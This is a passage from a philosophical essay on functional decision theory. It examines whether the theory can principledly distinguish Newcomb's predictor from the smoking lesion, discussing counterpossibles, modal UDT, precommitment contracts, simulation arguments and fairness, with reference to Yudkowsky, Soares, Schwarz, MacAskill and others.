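A natural standard between the coarse and fine ones is to compare two processes on many inputs. If the transparent box holds $2,000,000, any agent who wants money will take both boxes, and a predictor that models the agent's reasoning and knows about the change will forecast this. If a smoker who values smoking at only $1,000 is offered $5,000 to refrain, she will refrain, but a lesion she had before the offer will still be there. The lesion matched her function's output at the old payoffs but doesn't match it at the new ones.

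This is Chalmers's requirement of correct responses to other inputs, although he proposed it for minds, not decision problems. Similarly, in the 2026 pragmatic version of FDT, an agent feeds two processes a wide range of inputs and tries to make them diverge. Neither proposal specifically uses changed payoffs to separate predictors from lesions. Testing with changed payoffs has a clear advantage over experiments that give people new source code or teach them a new decision theory, because it changes the input and leaves the agent's function alone. It therefore also works for twins, who will both change their choices in the same way if both face new payoffs.

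The test gives less welcome results for some other forecasting methods. In the table, the agent follows FDT and has a gene that most one-boxers have.

| | $1,000 in the transparent box | $2,000,000 in the transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Forecast from a new simulation of her reasoning | One box | Both boxes |
| Forecast from a note of what a simulation returned at the usual payoffs | One box | One box |
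| Forecast from her gene alone | One box | One box |
| Forecast from records of what carriers of her gene chose at each payoff | One box | Both boxes |

The note fails the test, although it came from a perfect simulation. Newcomb's predictor might also fail, since the story doesn't require it to handle any other problem. FDT's supporters could instead test the process that produced the note, but they would then have to explain how far back to look, because every lesion was also produced by some process.

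The records of gene carriers are in effect a table of the function's inputs and outputs, although nobody modelled anyone's reasoning to compile them. If sharing a function is all that matters, consulting this table is a way to compute the function. FDT's supporters could accept this and say that a gene predictor with enough data deserves the same treatment as a simulator. But they could then no longer say that Newcomb's predictor is different because it models how the agent thinks.

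Crude predictors are hard to classify. Suppose a predictor writes "one box" for every follower of FDT, whatever the payoffs. An FDT agent who believes that its forecasts match her choices 99% of the time will take one box as long as the transparent box holds less than $980,000. The crude rule matches her choice below that amount and is wrong above it. To say whether the rule computes her function, FDT's supporters would have to decide which inputs matter and how many disagreements to allow. They might give more weight to payoffs close to the actual ones, but if they counted only the actual ones, they would be applying the coarse standard again, and the lesion would also qualify as computing her function.

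The test's result also depends on the agent. Some people might smoke at any price, in which case their function has the same output for every payoff and a permanent lesion matches it. Even if an agent responds to payoffs, the test shows what happens when the input changes, whereas an agent using FDT imagines a different output for the same input.

### Matches that an agent can exploit

Pragmatic FDT replaces the question of whether two algorithms are really the same with a definition that an agent can use. Let *f* be her decision process and *g* some other process, and let φ be a relabelling that turns the inputs and outputs of *f* into those of *g* and can be reversed. The two processes match if

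*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for the inputs *x* that matter. In words, relabelling an input and giving it to *g* has the same result as giving it to *f* and relabelling the output. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the signs of the outputs, so they match, and it doesn't matter what the foreign minus sign means. A match can be partial. Two thermostats from rival companies match if both switch the heating on below a certain temperature, even if they have no circuitry in common.

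The agent uses these matches as follows.

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and how much she expects to gain from it.
2. She looks for probable matches between her decision process and other things in the world, using evidence such as shared code, tests on many inputs, and randomised trials of a predictor's record.
3. For each match, she finds the way of deciding that would be best if the other process responded accordingly. She allows for the chance that the match isn't real and that the world will behave as CDT assumes.
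4. If the best of these beats CDT's act, she adopts it. Otherwise, she follows CDT.

A match that passes the last step is "exploitable". In the smoking lesion she finds no such match, so she smokes. The definition also addresses the worry about the US economy. Even if part of the economy mirrored her algorithm, she couldn't find that part or know whether a different decision would make it better or worse, so she can ignore it. Pragmatic FDT accepts that its advice therefore depends on what an agent can discover. Two agents with the same goals, facing the same predictor, could rightly choose differently because only one of them could recognise the match.

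It is less clear that the definition explains why the lesion doesn't count. Because matches can be partial, a perfectly correlated lesion matches the agent's choice on the only output that matters here. If she could exploit this match, she could secure $1,000,000 worth of health by giving up $1,000 worth of pleasure. Pragmatic FDT excludes the lesion because it would not respond to her decision. But the idea of a match was meant to settle whether something responds to her decision, so to this extent the appeal to exploitability is circular.

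The requirement for evidence does more to distinguish predictors from genes. Under pragmatic FDT, to establish a match with a gene, the agent would need a case in which the gene changed with her decision. Nobody sees a prediction change once it is made, either. But someone could see the same predictor give the same agent different forecasts as her circumstances and choices changed, while her genes stayed the same. This is good evidence, and it doesn't assume any verdict about smoking. However, it is the changed-payoffs test again, so it has the same trouble with notes, crude rules and records of gene carriers.

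### Whether the answer has to be objective

Demski makes two other replies to MacAskill in his comments on the critique. One is that FDT isn't the only theory that relies on facts about which computations are happening. Many people believe that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, whatever the brain is made of, and they would have to give up that belief if there were no fact about what it computes. Demski thinks he also needs such facts to reason about anthropic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which observer one is.

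This makes it harder to deny that there are such facts, at least for people who hold this view of the mind. But the kind of fact they need might not help FDT. Chalmers developed his strict account partly because he didn't want a mind to consist only in having the right outputs for each input. His account would exclude most predictors, including the psychologist who predicts an agent's choice from her writings. FDT needs a looser relation, one that can hold between an agent and a rough model of her that has none of her experiences.

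Demski also suggests that the answer may be partly subjective. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, already accept that two reasonable people can assign different probabilities in the same problem. Perhaps they can also differ about what would change if a function had another output. Demski concedes that less indeterminacy would still be better. Differences in probabilities also usually shrink as people see more evidence, whereas two people could know everything about a lesion and a smoker's brain and still disagree about whether they match well enough to count as computing the same function. If that disagreement is subjective, an agent who counts the lesion as an instance of her function and gives up smoking makes no mistake by FDT's standards.

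## What else changes when the function's output is imagined to differ

Even if we know which processes compute an agent's decision function, and the predictor's model is one of them but the lesion is not, FDT must still specify what the rest of the world is like when the function's output is imagined to differ. FDT recommends smoking only if a smoker's chance of cancer is unchanged in the world where she imagines her function returning "refrain". Soares and Levinstein's one firm rule for these imagined worlds is that all instances of a function change in "lock-step", which covers the predictor's model of her but not her arteries and lungs.

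### Supposing something impossible

If an agent's function returns "smoke", it does so necessarily, just as 6288 plus 1048 necessarily equals 7336. "If my function returned 'refrain', I would escape cancer" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. An FDT agent choosing between two acts can't avoid counterpossibles, because her function returns only one of those acts.

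The standard account of conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, doesn't help her. On that account, "if she struck the match, it would light" is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most like ours where she strikes it. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it counts as true. For a smoker whose function returns "smoke", it would be true both that she would escape cancer if it returned "refrain" and that she would get cancer if it did, so she can't use these conditionals to calculate an expected payoff.

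Schwarz reaches the same result from mathematical practice. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept that whatever follows from this supposition would be true if the supposition were. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then had it recommended two-boxing, box B would have been empty, and it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square.

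In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to picture the closest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he thinks that world's laws would be radically unlike ours. Either mathematics as a whole would be different, or the one falsehood would imply a contradiction and every statement would be true. This is as much a problem for the smoker as for the one-boxer. FDT tells her to smoke because her choice wouldn't affect whether she gets cancer, but if physics were different, she would have no reason to expect lesions to cause cancer, or to expect lesions at all.

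Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT that seems to avoid the impossible supposition. The agent imagines making her decisions with some other function, and copies whichever function would do best. They reject this variant because the predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually has. To keep the forecast in line with her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition. This argument overlooks that a predictor who studies her would have studied a different function if she had had one.

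### Coherent probabilities and other problems

Even if some counterpossibles are false, Schwarz doubts that an agent's probabilities can stay coherent under an impossible supposition. Suppose the axioms of arithmetic entail that the agent's function returns "smoke". When she imagines that it returns "refrain", she gives "smoke" a probability of 0. She presumably remains certain of the axioms, since someone who isn't sure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate anything. She is then certain of the axioms and certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference and belief, applies to FDT as well as CDT. But the theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

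Kocurek answers this worry by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every statement is either true or has a true negation. A theorist can still describe an intuitionist's beliefs with ordinary probabilities, as long as the theorist's "not" and the intuitionist's have different symbols. Similarly, an agent can suppose "A and not-A" in her own language while the theorist gives the classical contradiction a probability of 0. Her revised beliefs then obey the laws of probability as the theorist states them.

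On Kocurek's proposal, the agent considers other interpretations of her words, together with worlds where the impossible sentence is true under those interpretations, and checks what else is true there. She can thereby imitate reasoning about impossible worlds without assuming that there are any. This doesn't yet determine what a smoker should do, because "my function returns 'refrain'" might be true under one interpretation in a world where she has the lesion and under another in a world where she doesn't. Kocurek accepts that context has to determine which interpretations are reasonable, and that in this sense the problem remains. He claims only that it can be solved, and that several existing theories of counterpossibles might solve it.

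Schwarz also asks how far the imagined change spreads. Philosophers understand suppositions about particular events fairly well, but "FDT returns this output for this input" isn't about any particular time or place. In his example Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. The father's choice is a cause of the man's existence, just as the lesion is a cause of the smoker's act, but an FDT agent imagines only the father's choice changing with her function's output. The fact that the lesion came earlier therefore can't be enough to explain why she holds it fixed.

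The change might also spread to other decision problems. If imagining a different output for one problem also changes FDT's output for a second, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. To take an example that isn't his, suppose a smoker imagines FDT returning "refrain". FDT's formula recommends smoking, so perhaps she should imagine a different formula, such as EDT's. But EDT also recommends paying the blackmailer who writes about termites. If she expected such a letter, she would have to count the $1,000 she would pay as a cost of refraining. That seems absurd. To avoid it, FDT's supporters need a rule that changes one output and leaves the others alone, although all of them follow from the same formula.

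### Is the difficulty only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is its lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" without knowing whether they are contradictions. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function's output did. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and working out what follows.

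All this makes it plausible that agents can reason about their own outputs, but it is less clear that it makes FDT's answers correct. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent should imagine a different prediction much as we should expect elliptic curves to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians did reason like this. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that a counterexample to the theorem would yield an elliptic curve without a certain property, and Andrew Wiles later proved that all curves of that kind have the property. But Ribet derived one mathematical statement from another. Nobody can derive from "my function returns 'refrain'" that a lesion is still in someone's artery, so the comparison does not support the part of FDT that holds the cancer fixed.

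Another reply is that rival theories have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that under CDT an agent must imagine her act changing while her decision function behaves as before. Schwarz disagrees. He thinks a two-boxer who imagines taking one box also imagines her decision function returning "one box", and that nothing about this is impossible. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that even physical counterfactuals are ultimately mathematical, because physics is mathematics. A reader answered that causal counterfactuals are well defined for any system with a changing state, because one can change the state at some moment and work out what happens next, even if the change breaks a physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

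Demski's other comparison is more helpful to FDT. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Demski suggests that it may find it easier to learn that it controls both players than that they run on separate computers and don't affect each other. The same robot could learn that a permanent fault in its wiring doesn't respond to its choices. But it would learn both things by comparing rounds in which it chose differently, and its inputs would also have differed between those rounds. It would still have to extrapolate from those rounds to a case in which the same input produces a different output.

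### An agent that searches for proofs

Demski thinks the difficulty would be damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he points to toy models as evidence that there is a solution to find. The one he finds most interesting is modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory. The agent is a computer program that can reason about its own code, and the decision problem is also a program. The agent searches for proofs and never evaluates what would happen if a falsehood were true.

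1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each act for a proof that "if I take this act, I get this outcome".
3. If it finds a proof, it takes that act.
4. If no act has such a proof, it moves to the next outcome. If it reaches the end of the list, it takes a default act.

The "if" here is the one from elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. This doesn't make everything trivial again, because an agent whose axioms prove only truths never proves that it won't take an act. If it did, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. It would then take the act, and the first proof would be wrong. An act it won't take therefore remains "possible", in the sense that the agent can't rule it out while deciding.

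In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the program runs the agent's code to decide whether to fill box B. The agent finds no proof that either act yields $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box. In the smoking lesion, suppose that a line of the program sets the lesion before the agent's code runs. Whichever way that line sets it, the agent can prove that smoking yields $1,000 more than refraining, so it smokes. Modal UDT therefore agrees with FDT in both cases without using counterpossibles.

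But it does so only because someone wrote the lesion as a fixed line. As in the program-search version of FDT, the programmer has to decide before the agent runs how the lesion and the agent's code are linked.

With strong enough axioms, modal UDT provably gets the best available outcome in problems where only its act matters, but it can fail against predictors that themselves search for proofs about what it will do. For example, an agent that can work out a weaker predictor's forecast may treat the forecast as settled and take both boxes. Such failures are part of why Demski concedes that FDT two-boxes too often.

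### Asking what she would learn

An agent could avoid impossible suppositions more simply by asking what she would expect if she learned her function's output, a rule that Bentham's Bulldog identifies as updateless EDT. Mathematicians do something similar when they suppose that an unproved conjecture is true, since they don't know that they are supposing something false. The agent likewise doesn't know her function's output until she has finished deliberating. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of FDT's supporters hope for an "evidential version" of this kind, but say there is no formal definition of the conditional probabilities it needs. Demski credits logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, with significant progress. But he adds that so far it has produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT, which matches FDT in some problems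 and not in others.

The smoking lesion is one of the problems where they differ, and the reason is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that the algorithm returns "smoke" in 80% of people with it and 20% of people without it. As before, people with the lesion have a 1% chance of escaping cancer and everyone else has a 99% chance.

1. Before she deliberates, an agent thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion.
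2. If she learned that her algorithm returns "smoke", she would raise this to 80%, because 80% of people with such algorithms have the lesion.
3. Her chance of escaping cancer would then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 99%, or 20.6%. With the pleasure of smoking, she would expect $207,000.
4. If she learned that her algorithm returns "refrain", her chance of having the lesion would fall to 20%, and her chance of escaping cancer would be 79.4%. She would expect $794,000.
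5. She therefore refrains.

This is EDT's calculation with "my algorithm returns 'smoke'" in place of "I smoke", so it gives EDT's advice.

The second step fails for an agent who can read her own code and knows how common the lesion is among people with exactly that code. The lesion affects her output only through the code, so she learns nothing more about whether she has the lesion by calculating what the code returns. She would still learn what a predictor running the same code had predicted. She would therefore smoke and take one box, as FDT recommends.

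But this is the tickle defence again, with code in place of a craving, and it requires an unusual kind of knowledge. If she knew only that the lesion tends to produce algorithms that return "smoke", she could read every line of her code and still learn something about the lesion by finding out what the code returns. Where the method works, an EDT agent who knew the same facts and was unsure of the same calculation could also use it. EDT alone would then be enough to distinguish the predictor from the lesion.

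### Supposing that she is a different agent

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who refrains in this problem, since such agents are possible even if they don't follow FDT. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT, and hold this fixed under every supposition without explaining why.

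Kocurek develops a similar idea by distinguishing two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". For example, the number of planets is eight, and eight couldn't have been odd, but the number of planets could have been odd, because there could have been seven. Likewise, the algorithm an agent actually has couldn't have returned a different act for the same input, but she could have had a different algorithm. If "my algorithm returns 'refrain'" means that whatever algorithm she has returns "refrain", it describes an ordinary possibility. According to Kocurek, this reading is arguably enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing and smoking. It also suits people better, since most of them don't know what their algorithm is.

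The impossible reading matters only for an agent who is certain she would still have her actual algorithm no matter which output she supposed it to have. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. A person might meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming completely convinced of some decision theory. Artificial agents that can read their source code might also meet it, and he notes that FDT was originally developed for such agents. Most people don't meet the condition, so the problem of counterpossibles doesn't arise for them.

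It is less obvious that this reading keeps the lesion fixed. If a smoker had been the kind of agent who refrains, she might have been born without the lesion, or she might have had it and reasoned differently. People who refrain mostly lack the lesion, so the first possibility is at least as natural as the second. Kocurek gets the second by treating the supposition causally, so that the algorithm affects the forecast but not the lesion. This applies CDT's rule one step earlier, to the algorithm rather than the act. The agent imagines a different algorithm and traces its effects while holding its causes fixed.

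This clearly separates the predictor from the lesion and relies only on ordinary causation. However, Kocurek doesn't test it on the twin prisoner's dilemma, where it gives a result that FDT's supporters can't accept. Giving an agent a different algorithm doesn't change her twin's, so she should defect. To imagine her twin changing too, she would have to suppose that whatever made them alike had given them both a different algorithm. But reasoning back to the causes of her algorithm in this way would also let her reason back to the lesion.

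| What the agent supposes | Newcomb's forecast | Her twin's choice | The lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different act, with the same causes | Same | Same | Same |
| A different algorithm, with the same causes | Different | Same | Same |
| A different algorithm, because its causes differed | Different | Different | Different |
| A different output from the function she actually has | Different | Different | Same, according to FDT |

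Only the last supposition, the impossible one, gives all three results that FDT's supporters want. They therefore need counterpossibles for other agents too, not only for artificial agents that know their own code.

Soares and Levinstein face a similar choice in Psychopath Button, a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein prefer to define psychopathy by how a person would act in various circumstances. On that definition, when the agent imagines her algorithm returning "press", she also imagines being a psychopath, so she doesn't press the button. But they add that psychopathy could instead be something that partly controls her acts, in which case they would treat it like a lesion.

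Soares and Levinstein illustrate that treatment with Joyce's Murder Lesion. An agent considers shooting a despot, and 20% of people have a lesion that makes them bold enough to shoot but also causes them to miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. Soares and Levinstein argue that the lesion can affect only which algorithm the agent runs, not what FDT returns, because a fixed function's output depends only on its inputs. In their model, FDT's advice controls the agent's act with probability 1 − *y*, whether or not she has the lesion, so recommending "shoot" adds (1 − *y*) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10), or 2 − 2*y*, to expected utility. FDT therefore recommends shooting.

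This is a good reason not to draw an arrow from a lesion to the function's output. But the forecast in Newcomb's problem doesn't affect the function's output either, and an FDT agent still imagines the forecast changing when she imagines a different output. To keep the lesion fixed, she also needs a reason not to draw an arrow from the output to the lesion.

### Perfect correlations

The 2019 post *Counterfactuals*, which assumes a perfect predictor and a perfectly correlated lesion, looks for that reason in the physical details of the two problems. When people imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, they keep the link between brain and decision, so they give her a different brain and therefore a different prediction. When they imagine a non-smoker smoking, they break the link between lesion and smoking, so they don't give her the lesion.

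The post's explanation has two parts, and the first is how tightly things are coupled. It is hard to imagine a brain settling on one act while the body does another, unless something new, such as a chip, makes the final decision. Because the post's lesion acts on the core of the brain from outside, through hormones, we can imagine that the hormones never arrive. That would contradict the description of the problem, but it wouldn't be physically inconsistent. (It also explains only how someone with the lesion could refrain. For someone without it to smoke, the hormones or their effects would have to come from somewhere else.)

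The second part explains why we accept that this is still the same problem. According to *Counterfactuals*, some things in a problem have a purpose. A predictor is there to predict, so the problem seems broken if its prediction doesn't match the decision. The lesion is there both to influence behaviour and to cause cancer. If it loses one role, it still has the other, so the problem seems intact. *Counterfactuals* concludes that the right counterfactual depends partly on physics and partly on social and linguistic convention.

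The physical part doesn't separate the two problems. A two-boxer can agree that the brain and the decision always go together. She can say that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, his brain would have been different too, but the prediction would still have been "one box". This is physically consistent if there was a fault between the brain and the prediction, such as a scan that went wrong, which is as easy to imagine as hormones that never arrive. The coupling argument also makes the advice depend on where the lesion is, even though moving it a few centimetres wouldn't make smoking any more dangerous. If the lesion were in the core of the brain and no hormones were involved, its link to the decision might be as tight as the brain's own, and by this argument the smoker should perhaps refrain.

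So the post's account relies on convention to rule out the faulty scan, and this works only when the predictor is perfect. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, 1% of predictions are wrong. Someone who imagines taking both boxes and finding the million is imagining an unlikely case that the description allows, so no convention rules it out.

Counterfactuals do seem partly conventional. "If Caesar had commanded in Korea" can introduce a story about catapults or one about atomic bombs, depending on the speaker's purposes. *Counterfactuals* compares this to judging art, where people may agree about every detail of two paintings and still weigh the details differently. This does no harm in conversation, but a smoker who knows all the physical facts still has to decide whether to give up $1,000 worth of pleasure. Calling her condition "the smoking lesion" may suggest that its purpose in the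 story is to make people smoke, while calling it "the cancer lesion" may suggest that its purpose is to cause cancer. Her prospects are the same under either name, so if the name changes which counterfactual seems natural, she needs some other reason to base her decision on one rather than the other.

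## Whether the line has a reason behind it besides the verdicts

A critic can use the 2017 paper to argue that FDT's supporters drew the line to suit their answers. Yudkowsky and Soares first say that the agent who does best takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. They then ask how to square this with the argument that the two problems are alike, and only after that do they introduce a kind of dependence that predictions have and lesions lack. They can't derive a dependency graph from their definition, so they draw the graphs by hand, and those graphs produce the two answers. On the critic's view, "subjunctive dependence" is a name for whichever correlations make an agent one-box and smoke, and FDT's formula gives no independent reason for the verdicts.

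FDT's academic critics make a narrower criticism in print. Schwarz applies the phrase "tailored to FDT" to the standard of success by which FDT is supposed to beat its rivals. MacAskill says that it is "simply begging the question" to claim that FDT does better in the classic problems. He comes closest to saying that Yudkowsky and Soares tailored the line itself when he remarks that they need an account of computation that "gives them the answers they want", but that charge is still an inference from these complaints. If the main evidence for the line is that people who follow it succeed, and the measure of success already assumes the line, then only the verdicts support the line.

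Wanting a result before finding a reason for it is reasonable, since mathematicians usually believe a theorem before they prove it. Whether the distinction is principled depends on whether some reason for it would persuade a person with no view about either problem, and whether that reason supports treating predictors and lesions as FDT does.

### Contracts signed in advance

The best candidate is the argument about binding oneself, which Yudkowsky put forward in 2010. Suppose someone offers a CDT agent two contracts.

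1. The first binds her to take one box, and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. Without it, the predictor will probably foresee that she takes both boxes, and she expects $11,000. With it she expects $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to sign.
2. The second binds her not to smoke, and takes effect before any cancer spreads. It would cost her $1,000 worth of pleasure and leave her chance of cancer unchanged, so she refuses.

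The argument is good because the judge is a two-boxer. She values the contracts only for their effects, so a reader can agree with her without accepting one-boxing or a new kind of dependence.

The contracts aren't quite parallel. The first changes the agent's predisposition, which is the common cause of her act and the forecast, while the second changes her act but not the lesion. A defender of CDT could instead offer the agent a one-boxing contract that takes effect after the predictor has left, which she would refuse, and an operation to remove the lesion, which she would welcome. Still, making up her mind early changes the common cause in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking case, and that difference doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the verdicts.

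The claim that she should take one box when she has signed nothing goes a step further. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act, predictably, as if one had. They report that Joyce and another philosopher, Simon Burgess, reject this and accept that a rational person's choices can be inconsistent over time. Such a person signs if she gets the chance and otherwise takes both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is not a strong candidate for the correct one if following it means changing how one decides as soon as possible.

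Even if we grant that step, the contracts don't sort every case as FDT does.

| Case | Would a CDT agent sign beforehand? | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor who will examine her reasoning | Yes | Take one box |
| A predictor who checks a gene picked at random | No | Take both |
| A predictor who checks the commonest gene among two-boxers in a survey | No, because one signature won't change the survey | Perhaps take one, if the people surveyed decide as she does |
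| A forecast of her reasoning made before she was born | No, because it is too late | Take one box |
| A psychological twin who already exists | No, because her signature doesn't bind the twin | Cooperate |
| The lesion | No | Smoke |

The two tests agree about the random gene, which counts in the argument's favour because the argument was not drawn from that case. The old forecast is a harder case for the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would give up CDT for future problems but keep using it in those already under way. She would treat a forecast made before her birth like the lesion, as something already there. FDT treats it like any other forecast, because a function has the same output whenever it is computed.

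Supporters could ask what she would have signed if, impossibly, someone had offered her a contract before that forecast. The predictor would have taken the contract into account, while the lesion would have formed anyway, so this test draws the line where FDT does. But the argument was persuasive because a CDT agent would actually want the contract, and she has no use for one that nobody could have offered. Imagining an earlier contract also doesn't help with the twin, however early she signs.

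*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) builds a theory on this argument. It proposes a "great commitment", in which a person resolves now to do whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. The post claims that this gives the same advice as FDT, but it doesn't insist that the resulting acts are rational, so it doesn't need the step that Burgess and Joyce reject. It says that hardly anyone need worry about forecasts made before the commitment, because nobody has been predicting people closely enough for it to matter. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover the case where somebody has.

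The post doesn't try to separate predictors from lesions. Its notes treat the choice of counterfactuals as a separate question, part of the dispute between EDT and CDT. Someone who judges commitments by their effects will commit to smoking, while someone who judges them by what they are evidence of, and thinks that committing to smoke is a sign of the lesion, will commit to refraining. The great commitment is therefore a reason to keep to whichever policy one has committed to.

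### The possibility of being the simulation

Heighn, a blogger who has defended FDT since 2021, gives a different reason for one-boxing in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). If the predictor simulates the agent, the simulated agent sees the same things as the real one, so neither can tell which she is. Heighn concludes that the agent is making the same choice twice and should take one box.

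A version of Heighn's argument works for a CDT agent, so the argument doesn't need Heighn's starting assumption that the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. Let *s* be the agent's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose she cares how much money the real agent gets. If she is the simulation, choosing one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is real, choosing one box costs her $1,000. She should therefore take one box if *s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000, which holds when *s* is above about 0.1%. In the lesion problem she smokes, because a lesion doesn't simulate anyone, so ordinary causation is enough to separate the two problems.

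But the appeal to simulation covers fewer predictors than FDT does. One reader of the post imagined a predictor who deduces what the agent will do by analysing her brain, without running a simulation. FDT's advice stays the same, but the agent has no particular reason to think she might be simulated. Another reader replied that FDT doesn't require an agent to wonder whether she is in a simulation. That is correct, so the possibility of being simulated can't be what justifies FDT's line.

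### Who gets the most

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on results. "Utility has primacy", they write, and they think the precommitment argument is persuasive because FDT agents end up with more of what they want. Whether FDT agents do end up with more depends on which people we compare. The table assumes that everyone values smoking at $1,000.

| Comparison | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
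|---|---|---|
| Everyone who chose one act with everyone who chose the other | One-boxers do better | Refrainers do better |
| Only people with the same contents in box B, or the same lesion status | Two-boxers do better | Smokers do better |
| People who received a way of deciding at random, before any forecast | One-boxers do better | Smokers do better |

The first comparison gives EDT's answers. Smokers in the usual story die far more often than other people, so if a good record is reason enough to one-box, it is also reason enough to give up smoking. The second comparison gives CDT's answers. To get FDT's answers by counting winnings, we would have to use the first comparison for Newcomb's problem and the second for smoking, which is the tailoring FDT is accused of.

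The third comparison avoids this because it applies one procedure to both problems. If we assign people ways of deciding at random, the lesion will be equally common among smokers and refrainers, while the predictor will examine each person and respond to what it finds. Schwarz describes much the same test, in which an engineer wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime. He agrees that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's dispositions in this way. But the engineer cares only about what the design causes, so the answers match FDT's for the predictor and the lesion but not for a twin, as with Sjölander's experiment.

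Schwarz also doubts that the engineer's question is the right one. He prefers to ask which theory does better across a wide range of decision problems, however people came to face them. Someone already facing blackmail who can avoid ruin by paying $1 does much better by paying, as CDT recommends. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is better. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* takes a similar position, granting that one-boxers are better off on average but denying that this settles what is rational.

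MacAskill explains the disagreement by distinguishing a standard for right acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, checkmate is the standard for winning, but players follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are standards for right acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares seem mostly to be asking which procedure would serve an agent best over her lifetime, so in MacAskill's view FDT is "not playing the same game". He adds that none of the three theories would be the best procedure, since nobody could do their calculations at every moment. A causal decision theorist can say both that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

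Demski replies that the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy chooses the best acts. He points out that in many of the disputed problems, CDT and EDT agents would each choose FDT for later use, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT. This favours FDT, but it doesn't establish the whole of FDT's line. A CDT agent who rewrites herself today has a causal reason to make the new version one-box against predictors who will examine it, but not against those who have already finished examining the old one.

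Yudkowsky and Soares also say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she follows EDT, presumably because that would suggest she lacks the gene. EDT measures how glad we would be to hear something, so this test is not neutral about smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this kind of problem when it affects their opponents. Two-boxers say that taking both boxes "dominates" taking one, meaning that it is better whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, so dominance can't decide between theories. MacAskill makes the same point about expected utility, which two-boxers also claim to maximise. The dispute is over how to calculate it.

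### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for functional decision theory only in fair problems. This restriction is sensible, because any theory does badly if a mind reader fines its followers, and even a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet does well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who use it. They say Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to whether someone will take one box, not to how or why they do.

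Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't define fairness formally, and give an example. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and others may win, although the punishment depends only on what each person does. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of a CDT agent does. They don't know how to translate problems this way in general.

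Heighn attempts one such translation in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* (2023). In Schwarz's Procreation case, FDT tells a man to have children who will make him miserable, because his father followed FDT. Heighn calls this unfair because the father follows FDT whatever theory the son follows. In Heighn's version, each father follows the same theory as his son, so FDT's followers have children and exist, while CDT's followers do neither.

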